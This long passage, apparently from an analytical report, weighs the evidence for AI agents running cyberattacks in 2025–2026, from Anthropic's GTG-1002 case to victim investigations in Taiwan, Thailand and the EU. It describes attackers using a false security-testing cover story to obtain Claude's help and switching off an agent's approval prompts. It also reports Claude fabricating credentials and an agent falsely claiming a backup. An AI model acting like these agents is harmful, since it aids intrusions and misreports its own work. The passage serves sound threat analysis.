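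The group's working hours also suggest that people were supervising the attack. The attackers mostly worked from nine to six, stopped for lunch, took weekends off and appeared inactive on a Chinese holiday, which Anthropic offered as evidence that they were Chinese. If the agent could have continued without them, they had good reason to leave it running over the weekend. They may have preferred to run it only when they could watch, but they would still have been supervising it.

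### Invented passwords

The operators had good reason to check Claude's work. Anthropic reported that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. According to Klein, it sometimes said it had got into an internal system when it hadn't.

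An error like this does more damage in an intrusion than in most office work. If an agent acts as though it has an administrator's password when it doesn't, every later step that relies on the password will fail, and each failed attempt gives defenders another chance to notice. According to Anthropic, the operators had to validate every result Claude reported, which reduced the benefit of using it. The company called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

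The admission also makes the report more credible, since it makes the model look less capable. However, the time estimates are incomplete because both examples describe jobs that went smoothly. An operator who spent an afternoon discovering that a password did not exist would have done a much larger share of that day's work.

### The extortion case from earlier that year

Anthropic presented the campaign as an escalation from a case it had described three months earlier in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). In that case, a cybercriminal it labelled GTG-2002 had used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. The victims may have included at least 17 organisations in a month, among them healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Anthropic called the method "vibe hacking", after "vibe coding", which means describing a program to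 an AI and letting it write the code.

The criminal used Claude at almost every stage. It scanned for vulnerable systems, disguised malicious software and helped the criminal move through networks. It also analysed the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes asking for between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. The criminal had given it a file of preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing.

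In November, Anthropic said that people in the earlier case had been "very much still in the loop, directing the operations", while GTG-1002's operators intervened much less often. The August report offers some support for this contrast. It describes Claude giving the criminal guidance and "real-time assistance" during intrusions, which sounds like a mixture of assisted and supervised attack. GTG-1002 had a framework that could take a target through several phases and stop only for approval.

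But Anthropic described the earlier case less modestly at the time. The August report says Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions", including how to penetrate networks and which data to take. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Klein as saying that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". If both descriptions are right, the extortion case was already highly autonomous, and the step up to GTG-1002 was smaller than the November report implies. Anthropic gave no count of approvals or human working time for the August case, so outsiders can't measure the difference.

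The comparison also suggests that more autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more harm. Anthropic called the November campaign the larger of the two, and it did have more targets. But GTG-1002 got into perhaps four organisations, while the criminal in the other case, who directed more of the work, may have hit 17.

Both cases relate mainly to the fear that people who can already break into networks will do so faster and in more places. Klein thought the espionage campaign let an operator "scale themselves fairly dramatically", which is plausible. But GTG-1002 was previously unknown, so there is no record of what its members could do before they had Claude, and the ten-person team is Anthropic's estimate of what they would have needed without it.

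Anthropic went further and suggested that "less experienced and less resourced groups" could now potentially do the same. The campaign is poor evidence for that, because a well-resourced state group ran it and had to build a complicated framework before Claude was much use. The extortion case is somewhat better evidence, since one person seems to have done what might otherwise have taken a team, although that person was not a beginner and already had a file of preferred attack methods.

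### The dispute over Anthropic's report

Many security researchers doubted the November report or saw little use in it. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated it "90% Flex 10% Value". Critics often complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces of an attack that other organisations can search for in their own networks. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the report contained no intelligence defenders could act on, and that they could already detect the off-the-shelf techniques it described.

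Beaumont was right about the techniques, and Anthropic agreed. Graham told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new methods of attack. This doesn't undermine the claim about autonomy, because an agent can use familiar tools without supervision. The missing indicators are a more serious problem, because without them defenders couldn't check whether they were among the targets, and no one else could compare Anthropic's account with independent records.

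Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated and which the attackers could have done with standard tools. They also didn't know how often people had to intervene or how reliable Claude's output was. Confirming the 80 to 90 per cent figure would require these facts. Graham repeated the figure in testimony a month later without supplying them.

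Others doubted that the attackers could have got so much out of Claude. According to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, the security specialist Dan Tentler asked why attackers would get results from these models that other people could not. Anthropic's own account partly answers his question. The attackers had the usual trouble with Claude inventing facts, failed against most of their targets, and had built a framework that most Claude users lack.

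The computer security researcher Toby Murray and others raised the issue of Anthropic's commercial interest. Heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported that another researcher, Daniel Card, called the whole thing "a marketing stunt". Anthropic used the report to recommend AI to defenders, and mentioned that its own investigators had relied heavily on Claude. Graham used the case before Congress to argue for government testing of models and for keeping advanced chips out of China. These interests are a good reason to distrust the most impressive-sounding parts of the account, such as the percentage, but a weaker reason to think that Anthropic invented the campaign, which also embarrassed the company.

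In response to the complaint about evidence, Klein said Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others. Graham added that the recipients included rival AI developers. Sharing with rivals provides some check, because a competitor that received worthless indicators would have had a reason to complain. But the public can't inspect what Anthropic shared, and no recipient appears to have published its own account of the campaign.

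Graham testified under oath, which made a false statement riskier for him, but the members of Congress who questioned him had no evidence of their own. Some went beyond his evidence. Magaziner spoke of an attack "against our country" and on "U.S. organizations", while Graham, in his written statement, described the targets as "foreign governments and global companies".

The attribution to China is hard to check for the same reason. Besides the working hours, Anthropic cited the network the group used to hide its activity, and targets that matched known Chinese interests. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not disclose. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington responded that tracing cyberattacks is complex, and accused the United States of using cybersecurity to "smear and slander" China.

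Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a state group with access to private models would use an American company's product, where somebody was likely to notice. She suggested that the attackers wanted the publicity. Graham's simpler explanation was that they probably chose Claude because it was good at coding and at working as an agent.

Anthropic has since changed its practice and included indicators of compromise in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September. Martin (2026) noted in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that security experts largely applauded the report, although it has no overall figures for misuse. In the report, Anthropic says that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and that anyone can now download a framework that does much the same job.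 If so, the obstacle that Klein considered the hardest in 2025 has become much smaller. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents took.

### What the catalogue entries confirm

MITRE has also added the campaign to ATT&CK, its catalogue of attackers' methods. *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* lists more than 20 techniques that the group used, from scanning for flaws to creating an account on a victim's system. The entry translates Anthropic's narrative into terms that defenders already use, so they can see which of their existing controls apply. It also shows that MITRE considered the case credible and important enough to include, which may look like the outside confirmation that the sceptics wanted.

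MITRE's entry cites the same source for each technique, and its summary lists seven kinds of activity in the same words and order as Anthropic's report. It doesn't show that MITRE examined Claude's logs or a victim's network. Where MITRE differs from Anthropic, it is more cautious. It describes the attacker as having a "likely China nexus", whereas Anthropic had "high confidence" that the attacker was state-sponsored. It mentions "minimal human involvement" but omits Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

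AI Incident Database's *GTG-1002*, a page in a public collection of harms involving AI, attaches "reportedly", "purported" or "allegedly" to almost every claim about the campaign. Malpedia's *GTG-1002*, part of a catalogue of malicious software, uses no such qualifiers. It adds that the campaign lasted 18 months and focused on military and energy-related data. Neither detail appears in Anthropic's report, and 18 months is hard to reconcile with Graham's testimony that the company caught the group within two weeks of its first confirmed attack activity.

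## What AI companies' records of misuse show

Anthropic rated GTG-1002 as the highest-risk attacker it had seen, so the espionage campaign is a poor guide to what most attackers do with AI. AI companies are well placed to find out, because they can read what customers ask their models to do. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that their employer, Anthropic, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

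### The study of 832 accounts

The researchers studied only some of the accounts that Anthropic investigated and banned during the year, keeping those with enough detail to match against MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. They summarised what each account had done, picked out the techniques in the summary and matched each one to an entry in the catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. ATT&CK groups its entries under 14 goals, such as initial access and exfiltration, and the observed techniques covered all of them.

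This selection probably left out people who gave up after a question or two, since they would have left little to match. The study also counts each account as one "actor", though one group may hold several accounts.

Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, called ARiES (AI Risk Enablement Score). The score adds three components: the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the damage that followed or could have followed. Traditional formulas for security risk multiply their components, so a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero. In an invented example, someone gets Claude to write working malware but never uses it, and an analyst gives the case 8 points out of 10 for threat, 9 for the model's contribution and 0 for damage. Multiplying gives 0, while adding gives 17 out of 30. Guru and colleagues wanted such cases to stand out before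 anyone got hurt. They acknowledge that a high score shows how worrying a case looks and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

The most alarming result is the rise in the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher, from about 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. But the people behind most of the 832 accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. Those behind 574 accounts (69 per cent) used it to develop tools, nearly always malware. Only 54 accounts (6.5 per cent) involved lateral movement, which means getting from one computer on a network to another, such as from a museum's web server to its accounts computer. Lateral movement made up less than 1 per cent of all the observations.

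Those 54 accounts scored 56.4 on average, against 46.8 for the whole group, and no other technique was as good a sign of high risk. Attackers outside the 6.5 per cent may also have moved beyond the first machine they entered, either by hand or with other software.

Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the jump from 33 to 56 per cent. If Anthropic's filters got better at spotting people who were already inside a network, the share of risky accounts would have risen even if attackers had changed nothing. As evidence of a real change, the researchers point to techniques that imply an attacker has already got in. Between the two halves of the year, searches for user accounts rose by 8.9 per cent and automated exfiltration by 6.2 per cent, while tool development fell by 12 per cent. But better detection of intruders could have produced the same shift.

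These changes are also small compared with the jump in the ratings. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. The position of the line between low and medium risk may explain the jump. Over the whole year, between a third and 56 per cent of accounts were above that line, so it must be fairly close to the middle of the group, where a modest rise in scores can move many accounts across it. The study also reports that most accounts in the second half were rated medium, which would mean that at most about 6 per cent were rated high or critical.

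### Why the framework may matter more than the techniques

In this study, neither attackers' technical skill nor the range of their methods was much help in predicting risk, though security analysts often judge attackers by both. The number of techniques an account used had a correlation of only 0.27 with its risk score. Technical skill was itself part of the score and had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of it, so differences in skill accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in the rest of the score.

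GTG-1002 is the researchers' main example. It scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, though dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many and several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues conclude that the agent framework set it apart by letting Claude link one stage of an intrusion to the next and decide what to do along the way. ATT&CK has no entry for this, so an attacker who asks for help with reconnaissance, entry and lateral movement on three separate days gets the same three entries as one whose agent does all of it overnight.

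The data show that the number of techniques doesn't explain the scores. It is plausible that frameworks do, but the data can't show this because the study had no measure of frameworks to compare with the scores, and it relies largely on one group. The score also includes Anthropic's own judgement of how much the model contributed, so a group whose agent did most of the work would tend to score highly anyway.

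Four-fifths of the accounts in the study had misused Claude Code, which is an agent, and they were no riskier than those that used only the chat window. Many of them presumably used it to write software, as legitimate customers do. This makes most of the misuse closer to an assisted attack than a delegated one, even though an agent was involved.

### The cases from September 2026

Three months later, Anthropic described individual operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Agents had a much larger role in these operations than in the typical banned account. The table lists four of them.

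| Group | Reach | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Targeted more than 20 organisations; copied mail from at least eight | Chose each target and refined the agents' instructions |
| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal group | In one case, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers | Set general goals and let agents work out the steps |
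| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking espionage | Targeted about 50 organisations; took data from or entered at least three | Built the workflows and stepped in during intrusions |
| GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist | Targeted 42 political and related organisations; entered at least 14 | One person managed a team of agents |

GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to the Russian group known as Midnight Blizzard, used AI agents to help its malware avoid detection. When defenders learn to recognise an attacker's malware, the attacker has to spend time and money on a new version. The group's agents checked whether security products had detected its programs, and altered and rebuilt any detected program until it went unnoticed. Anthropic concluded that AI had shifted the burden back onto defenders, though it added "at least in theory" to its claim that attackers could now outpace them. It gave no figure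 for how often the rebuilt malware got past a real victim's defences.

The group's operations involved different degrees of autonomy. Agents ran commands on victims' machines and moved through their networks under a person's direction, which makes those intrusions supervised attacks. But scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and copied files from victims' cloud storage with nobody involved. Among other things, the group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. It also redirected hotel guests' internet traffic to its own servers so it could infect their devices. Microsoft had published a report on that method in July, which gives at least this part of Anthropic's account some outside support.

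The suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it unless the victim pays, wanted money. In the case in the table, one affiliate went on to copy login tokens, which let their holder into an account without a password. The affiliate took more than 2,100 sets of tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, and according to Anthropic, "AI agents performed nearly all of the work." In another intrusion, an attacker went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. These are delegated attacks, or close to it, although people still decided whom to extort and what to do with the data.

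The number of victims depended partly on whom the attackers chose. They reached 200 organisations by breaking into one provider, as NotPetya's makers had reached many more through a single tax program. A separate attack was less autonomous than the one on the provider but had more victims. The attacker took data from thousands of a software company's customers, using Claude mainly to understand the company's systems and build tools for copying the data. Anthropic warns that autonomy and harm are separate, and says that people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins in its report.

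Anthropic also claims that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", which reflects the fear that AI will let people carry out attacks that were previously beyond their abilities. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) put a version of the claim in its headline. But few of the people in these cases look like beginners. The hacktivist built a custom scanner and used an undocumented flaw. Two members of GTG-10007 were undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking.

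The best evidence for the claim is Anthropic's remark that the ShinyHunters operators often "may not directly understand each target environment" and left the details to the AI. That description would fit an unskilled attacker, but it would also fit an expert who sends agents into 40 networks and has no time to study any of them.

The cases are better evidence that agents let attackers hit more targets. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal with a record of breaking into hotel-booking and financial companies, turned to the AI industry and attacked about thirty companies in roughly four days. The attacker found one method that worked and adapted it slightly for each target. But Anthropic doesn't say how many of the companies the attacker broke into, and every attempt to reach the main target, an unreleased Claude model, failed.

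### Why "a majority" does not mean most attackers

Anthropic says that AI carried out or orchestrated "a majority of the operations described in this report". That may not hold for misuse in general, because the company also says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. An operation run by agents is much more likely to be notable than a request for help with a phishing email.

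Suppose a company catches 1,000 attackers in a year, 20 of whom used agents to run their intrusions. It publishes the ten most striking cases, and six come from those 20. Agents ran 60 per cent of the published operations, but only 2 per cent of the attackers used them this way. The company could have published the same ten cases if 500 of the 1,000 had used agents. A majority among the published cases is therefore compatible with almost any share among attackers in general.

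CyberScoop quoted the warning about typical misuse in full. But a few paragraphs later, it cited the majority to support a claim about attackers in general, that AI has erased the difference in skill between state hackers and amateurs.

The June study is a better guide to ordinary misuse because its researchers didn't choose accounts for being remarkable. But its figures may be out of date. The study stopped in March 2026, while the September cases run to August, and attackers may have started relying on agents more in between. To find out, Anthropic would have to repeat the study with the same rules for choosing and scoring accounts.

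### OpenAI's and Microsoft's reports

OpenAI's most recent misuse report with detailed hacking cases appears to be *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025). OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive users since February 2024, including some that ran scams or spread propaganda. It found that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and did not gain new offensive abilities from its models.

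Two of the cases are assisted attacks, similar to what most of Anthropic's 832 accounts did. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), people who appeared to belong to Russian-speaking criminal groups used ChatGPT to develop and refine malware, including programs that steal passwords. In OpenAI's *Phishing and scripting support* (2025), the people behind the accounts showed signs of working for Chinese intelligence, were interested in Taiwan's semiconductor industry, and used ChatGPT for help with phishing and short programs.

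OpenAI's later reports don't help much in judging whether this has changed, because they cover other kinds of abuse. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) dealt with scams and influence operations. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) each covered two influence operations. The absence of published cases doesn't show whether attackers still use ChatGPT as they did in 2025 or now run agents through it.

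Microsoft monitors customers' computers, email and cloud accounts, so it can notice an intrusion no matter which company's model the attacker used. But the traces on a victim's machine may not show whether a model or a person chose each step, which Anthropic can often tell from its own logs.

In April 2026, Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) said that a person was typically still behind these attacks and that fully autonomous AI was not running campaigns. The company's annual Digital Defense Report, dated 1 October, goes further, saying in its introduction that agents are "beginning to automate more of the attack lifecycle" (Microsoft, 2026). Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, relays the report's finding that AI has cut from days to minutes the time attackers need to find passwords, move through a network and copy data. He also reports that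 sophisticated attackers' campaigns need only limited intervention from their operators.

Yet a Microsoft employee's summary of the same report (2026) says that the volume of AI-orchestrated attacks remains low and that most complex end-to-end intrusions still have "meaningful human direction". These statements are compatible if people mostly set the goal and approve a few important steps, as GTG-1002's operators did. They also agree with the finding in Anthropic's June study that agent-run intrusions were a small share of the total. However, the main reporting period ended in June 2026, so the volume may no longer be low.

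All three companies say the attacks are of familiar kinds. Anthropic says that none of its September cases relied on an entirely new technique, and Microsoft's researchers found more speed and scale but no new methods. The companies have commercial reasons to make either claim. Reporting new methods could impress customers with the danger, while reporting old ones suggests that the AI models they sell have not created a new kind of threat.

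### What these records miss

A company's records cover only the people who used its own products. OpenAI acknowledged this in the June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, calling itself "only one part of the world of AI" and welcoming reports by Google and Anthropic. Attackers also combine products, and OpenAI noted in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that they may use different models at different points in an operation. If an attacker plans an intrusion with one company's model and carries it out with another's, the first company may record a few odd questions and the second only the commands, so either could misjudge how much of the attack AI had done.

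AI companies have no records of misuse when people run open-weight models on their own computers, and banning an account doesn't stop a system that runs on those models. In a case that involved surveillance rather than an intrusion, a consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance system, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The system ran on local models, so it kept operating after Anthropic banned the account.

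Microsoft estimates that open-weight models are about seven months behind closed ones at orchestrating attacks. If that gap holds, by the end of 2026 attackers could do much of what they did with Claude early that year using a model that nobody monitors. AI companies might then record less misuse even as the number of attacks rose, because attackers had switched to unmonitored models.

The records also leave out anyone the company failed to notice. The hacktivist in Anthropic's report used stolen API keys for a month. These are the codes that let software use a model and charge the work to a customer's account, so the attacker's requests were mixed with those of the keys' owners. Anthropic eventually found this person, but it can't count the attackers it missed. Skilled attackers are probably better at hiding, so the records probably underrepresent the most capable groups. They may also overrepresent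 attacks that use agents, if an agent that makes thousands of requests is easier to spot than a person who makes ten.

Company records are weakest on what happened to the victims. Anthropic can see a command that Claude sent and often the response, but not everything that happened in the victim's network before or afterwards. It could only estimate that the databases the hacktivist took were between 12 and 26 gigabytes in size. The ShinyHunters affiliates said they could remotely control the car chargers an energy company had installed in its customers' homes. Anthropic presents this as the attackers' claim, which the energy company would have to check by examining its own systems.

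## Attacks reconstructed by victims and outside investigators

Victims and the security companies that help them can see much of the harm that is missing from AI companies' records. They may have a wrecked database, a record of the commands that wrecked it and sometimes a copy of the attacker's files. But they have to infer whether a person, a script or an AI agent chose those commands, so their accounts are usually better evidence that harm occurred than that an AI agent acted autonomously.

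### How to tell an agent from a person or a script

Speed is the most obvious sign of an agent, but it is weak evidence on its own because ordinary scripts are also fast. Recovery from an unexpected error is stronger evidence, since a script can only respond in ways its author wrote down, but people can recover from such errors too. To make a good case for an agent, an investigator needs to see the attacker adapt to an unexpected error faster than a person could. Even then, a person may have given the agent an order between two bursts of activity.

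Investigators also look at how the commands are written. Language models tend to explain their code in comments, even in a command that will run only once. Such comments suggest that a model wrote the code, though anyone can fake them. They don't show that an agent ran it, because an attacker can ask a chatbot for a script and run it by hand.

In May, Google attributed a zero-day exploit to AI because the code read like a textbook. It also said that the flaw came from a mistaken assumption about what the program could trust, and that language models spot such mistakes better than conventional testing tools do. This makes it more plausible that a model helped find the flaw, though people find such flaws too. No victim has been confirmed, and nothing in the case shows that an agent was involved.

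The best evidence comes from attackers' servers left open to the internet, from which investigators can copy the agent's settings, instructions and logs. Andy Piazza, who directs threat research at Unit 42, told IT Brew that his team could read the "instructions they were passing to the LLMs" on one such server. But attackers may never have used a tool found on such a server against a victim, and they may have deleted files or sent orders through a channel that left no copy. Open servers are also a poor sample of attackers, since careful attackers don't leave theirs open.

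### What attackers left on their own servers

The server that Piazza's team read belonged to the Chinese-speaking attacker behind what Unit 42 called an autonomous hacking campaign. The agent exposed the attacker's whole workspace when it responded to a Telegram command by starting a file server in the wrong folder.

The files included the log of a session on 7 May 2026, in which the attacker ran Hermes, an open-source agent framework, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Unit 42 recovered one initial task and no later instructions. The agent looked for servers with a known flaw in a program for building AI workflows. It found 84 installations. Only one looked vulnerable, and the agent couldn't get into it because the server lacked a setting that the exploit needed. The agent decided that the program wasn't worth more effort, compared ten families of products and picked another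 program to target. It found more than 25,000 installations of that program in China and sampled about 100. Three ran vulnerable versions, but the agent couldn't get into those either, and the log ends there.

This is the clearest delegated attack among the 2026 investigations, but it achieved nothing. Working by hand, the same attacker took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. The log may be incomplete, since the attacker could have sent further orders through Telegram. OpenAI partly corroborated Unit 42's account, confirming that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign.

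Unit 42 argues that the agent failed only narrowly, because targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. That is true, but finding the few machines with weak settings is a large part of an attacker's work. The company also says the agent did "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes", which is hard to reconcile with a sample of about 100 machines. The agent's change of plan after its first failure is better evidence of progress, since older attack software was bad at adapting when an attack failed.

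Two months later, another open server revealed an intrusion in progress at Thailand's Ministry of Finance. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Diachenko, 2026) describes 585 files that Hunt.io, a company that tracks attackers' servers, copied from it between 9 and 13 July. The files included malware, stolen passwords and scripts that named the ministry's internal machines. The operator was also using Hermes, and had switched off the prompts that make it wait for approval before running risky commands.

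Only five of the files are logs of the agent's work. They show it looking for ways to gain more control over ministry machines and searching a folder of office documents and personnel records going back to 2012. The investigators say the operator told it to search that folder. The agent did not have to ask permission because the prompts were off, but the operator may still have given it frequent orders. For example, the museum thief could tell an agent to look round the web server, read the results, and then tell it to search the accounts computer. The thief would be making the important decisions even though the agent never asked for approval.

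Hunt.io and Diachenko say that the agent "largely" drove the attack. The logs support this for the exploration but not for the break-in, and the investigators couldn't determine how the break-in happened. They found no evidence that the operator took the personnel records. The ministry had not acknowledged the incident or answered the reporter's questions when The Record published *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry*. Thai cybersecurity officials acknowledged receiving Hunt.io's warning, but that does not confirm the intrusion.

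Hermes is a popular general-purpose tool, so traces of it are not in themselves evidence of an attack. Hunt.io got 575 hits when it searched open servers for the tool's result files, but did not establish how many belonged to attackers.

The evidence behind Google's slogan about an "era of autonomous attacks" also came from an open server, which held exploit_agent, the tool that turned published fixes into exploits. According to Matthews, the researchers found stolen data there, and signs that the operator was especially interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The data suggests that somebody had broken into those victims' systems, but it doesn't show that they used exploit_agent, because the server also held other attack tools.

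Google has less evidence about other frameworks. It observed one called CAIRN in intrusions against targets that included the American aerospace sector. It also saw a tool based on another, PentAGI, scanning organisations across Asia. In May it had described a suspected Chinese group using two similar frameworks against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security platform. The Asian cases mostly involve searching for flaws, which ordinary scanners already did without supervision.

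### Intrusions recorded command by command

Sysdig, a cloud security company, recorded the commands in two attacks as they arrived. In one, on 10 May, an attacker used a known flaw to enter a server on which people write and run code. The attacker found cloud credentials there, used them to get the key to a second machine, and copied an internal database from that machine. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, attributes the steps after the break-in to an AI agent.

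Clark, who directs Sysdig's threat research, bases his case mainly on the last 113 seconds. The commands limited the length of their results and separated them with markers, which would make them easier for a model to read. One command began with a comment in Chinese that translates as "See what else we can do." The attacker also reused a password that an earlier command had just found, and went directly to a table called "credential", although nothing on the machine identified the application that used the database. Clark thinks a model guessed what such a database usually contains.

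The guess is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attacker had asked the database for a list of its tables eight seconds earlier and the name may have come from that list. A person pasting in prepared commands could also have matched the pace of eight short sessions in 113 seconds, or about one every 14 seconds. Clark also points to the six internet addresses the commands came from, but he also says the attacker was using a service that changes the address automatically. An agent is still the most likely explanation for all the signs together, though not the only possible one.

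Clark also says that the attack took under an hour, but his timeline runs to almost 69 minutes. That includes a 48-minute pause between the end of the session on the first machine and the first use of the stolen credentials. A person could have read the results during the pause and decided what to do next. Someone may therefore have supervised the attack even if an agent issued every command.

The evidence for an agent is much better in Sysdig's other case, from late June. An attacker entered one server through a known flaw, searched it for passwords and then attacked a separate database server. There the attacker encrypted 1,342 configuration items, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, calls it the first documented ransomware operation that a language model drove "end-to-end". (JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for the attacker.)

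The agent sent more than 600 pieces of code, full of comments explaining why it took each step. When it couldn't log in to an account it had created, it was testing two possible causes within 12 seconds. Thirty-one seconds after the failure, it sent 15 lines of new code that deleted the account and rebuilt it by a different method. The next login worked. A script could have done this only if its author had foreseen the problem, and a person could hardly have found the cause and written the fix in half a minute. Clark also reports that the agent acted on ordinary text in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text, which a conventional scanner would not have done.

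He calls that text "planted" and mentions a file saved "inside the jail", which suggests that the first server was a decoy for watching attackers, although his report doesn't say so. Sysdig reconstructed the damage to the database server from code it captured on the first machine. It has not named the victim, so others can't easily check how much the victim lost.

The known human role grew as Sysdig explained more about the case. In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark said that a person had chosen the victim and set up the attacker's servers. The agent also used a database administrator's password that it had not found during the recorded attack. Clark's report lists the password's origin as unknown, while CyberScoop inferred that a person had obtained it in an earlier break-in. McCann (2026), in *Industry Alarmed as First Agentic AI Ransomware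 Attack Is Discovered*, states this as fact. Whoever supplied the password, this was probably a delegated attack, in which a person chose the target and an agent did nearly everything after entry.

The extortion was badly botched. The agent displayed the encryption key once and did not save it, so Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying. However, a copy may survive in the agent's logs, since the agent evidently read the results of its other commands. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from developers' documentation. It is also a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, so Clark can't tell whether the model made up the payment details or the attacker supplied them. The agent wrote in its code that it had backed up the victim's data before deleting it, but Clark found no evidence of a backup.

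An experienced criminal checking the agent's work would presumably have noticed the lost key, so the mistake suggests that the agent had little supervision, and perhaps that the operator was a beginner. Clark goes further and says that the skill needed to run ransomware has dropped to "whatever it costs to run an agent". But nobody knows who the operator was or how much skill went into preparing the attack, and the attack may have earned nothing.

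*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes Unit 42's investigation of a more competent ransomware attack on an unnamed company. The attacker's agents mapped the network, collected passwords and took over administrator accounts in less than ten hours. Unit 42 estimates that human teams would normally have needed about two weeks. The agents also left the victim an 80-page audit of its security. They failed to plant backdoors in one system because it blocked unapproved changes to its code.

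Part of the evidence that AI was used in that case is the attacker's own statement during ransom negotiations, and someone demanding a ransom has good reason to sound formidable. But Unit 42 also found simultaneous requests to several models, and files the agents had used to pass information to each other. It says that the attacker used AI to breach the network "autonomously", but the attack was supervised, since Unit 42's own diagram shows a person setting objectives and making "consequential decisions".

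Google's third-quarter findings included a campaign to steal login details that attackers built and launched in under six hours. According to CyberInsider, the attackers had already broken into an organisation's cloud systems and ran the agents from there, which made their traffic look legitimate. The six hours don't include that break-in. The agents followed written playbooks for managing scans and dealing with errors, so they did not need continuous direction, and the attack was close to a delegated one. They collected thousands of login details belonging to others.

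### What governments and other victims have confirmed

The July attack on Taiwanese government systems has the fullest outside confirmation. Dream, an Israeli AI company, recovered about 1,400 files from the attackers' workspace. According to Dream's account in SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*, the attackers launched 12 waves over roughly four days, with up to eight agents working at once on different targets or techniques. They mapped 21 connected government systems, cracked 85 employees' accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that the Financial Times, citing a source familiar with the matter, identified the target as Taiwan.

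Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the next day that attackers had used AI agents against government agencies. It had been issuing alerts since 20 July, more than three weeks before the newspaper's report, so it probably had its own evidence. Its statement, which Al-Monitor (2026) carried, described a mix of manual operations and agent-assisted attacks, and did not confirm that the attack was fully autonomous. A security researcher also said "there's still a human in there somewhere" in The Next Web's *Taiwan says AI agents helped hack its government in four days*.

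The monthly bulletin of Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, *資通安全網路月報* (2026), confirms some of the harm. It says that attackers using Hermes and OpenClaw, another open-source agent, broke into a cloud service, caused a data leak, and exploited existing weaknesses in some websites. The figures for accounts and records come from Dream. Security Affairs' *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* adds that the operation expanded to "hit" a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, but "hit" could mean anything from a scan to a break-in.

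The European Commission has confirmed less about how its attackers worked. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, reports that the Commission detected the first signs on 22 October and acknowledged the attack four weeks later, after Politico had revealed it. "Indeed we can confirm that this was done with AI tools," its spokesperson said in The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026), but he did not name the tool. An EU official told Politico that CERT-EU, the security team for the EU's institutions, had identified it as Artex, an open-source framework released in July that uses commercial AI models to find and exploit flaws. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026), this was the first time the EU had reported an attack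 with an AI tool.

The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days. Some of the disruption occurred because the Commission took several services offline to protect them. The Commission found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff in general, though it notified "affected individuals". It knew of no ransom demand.

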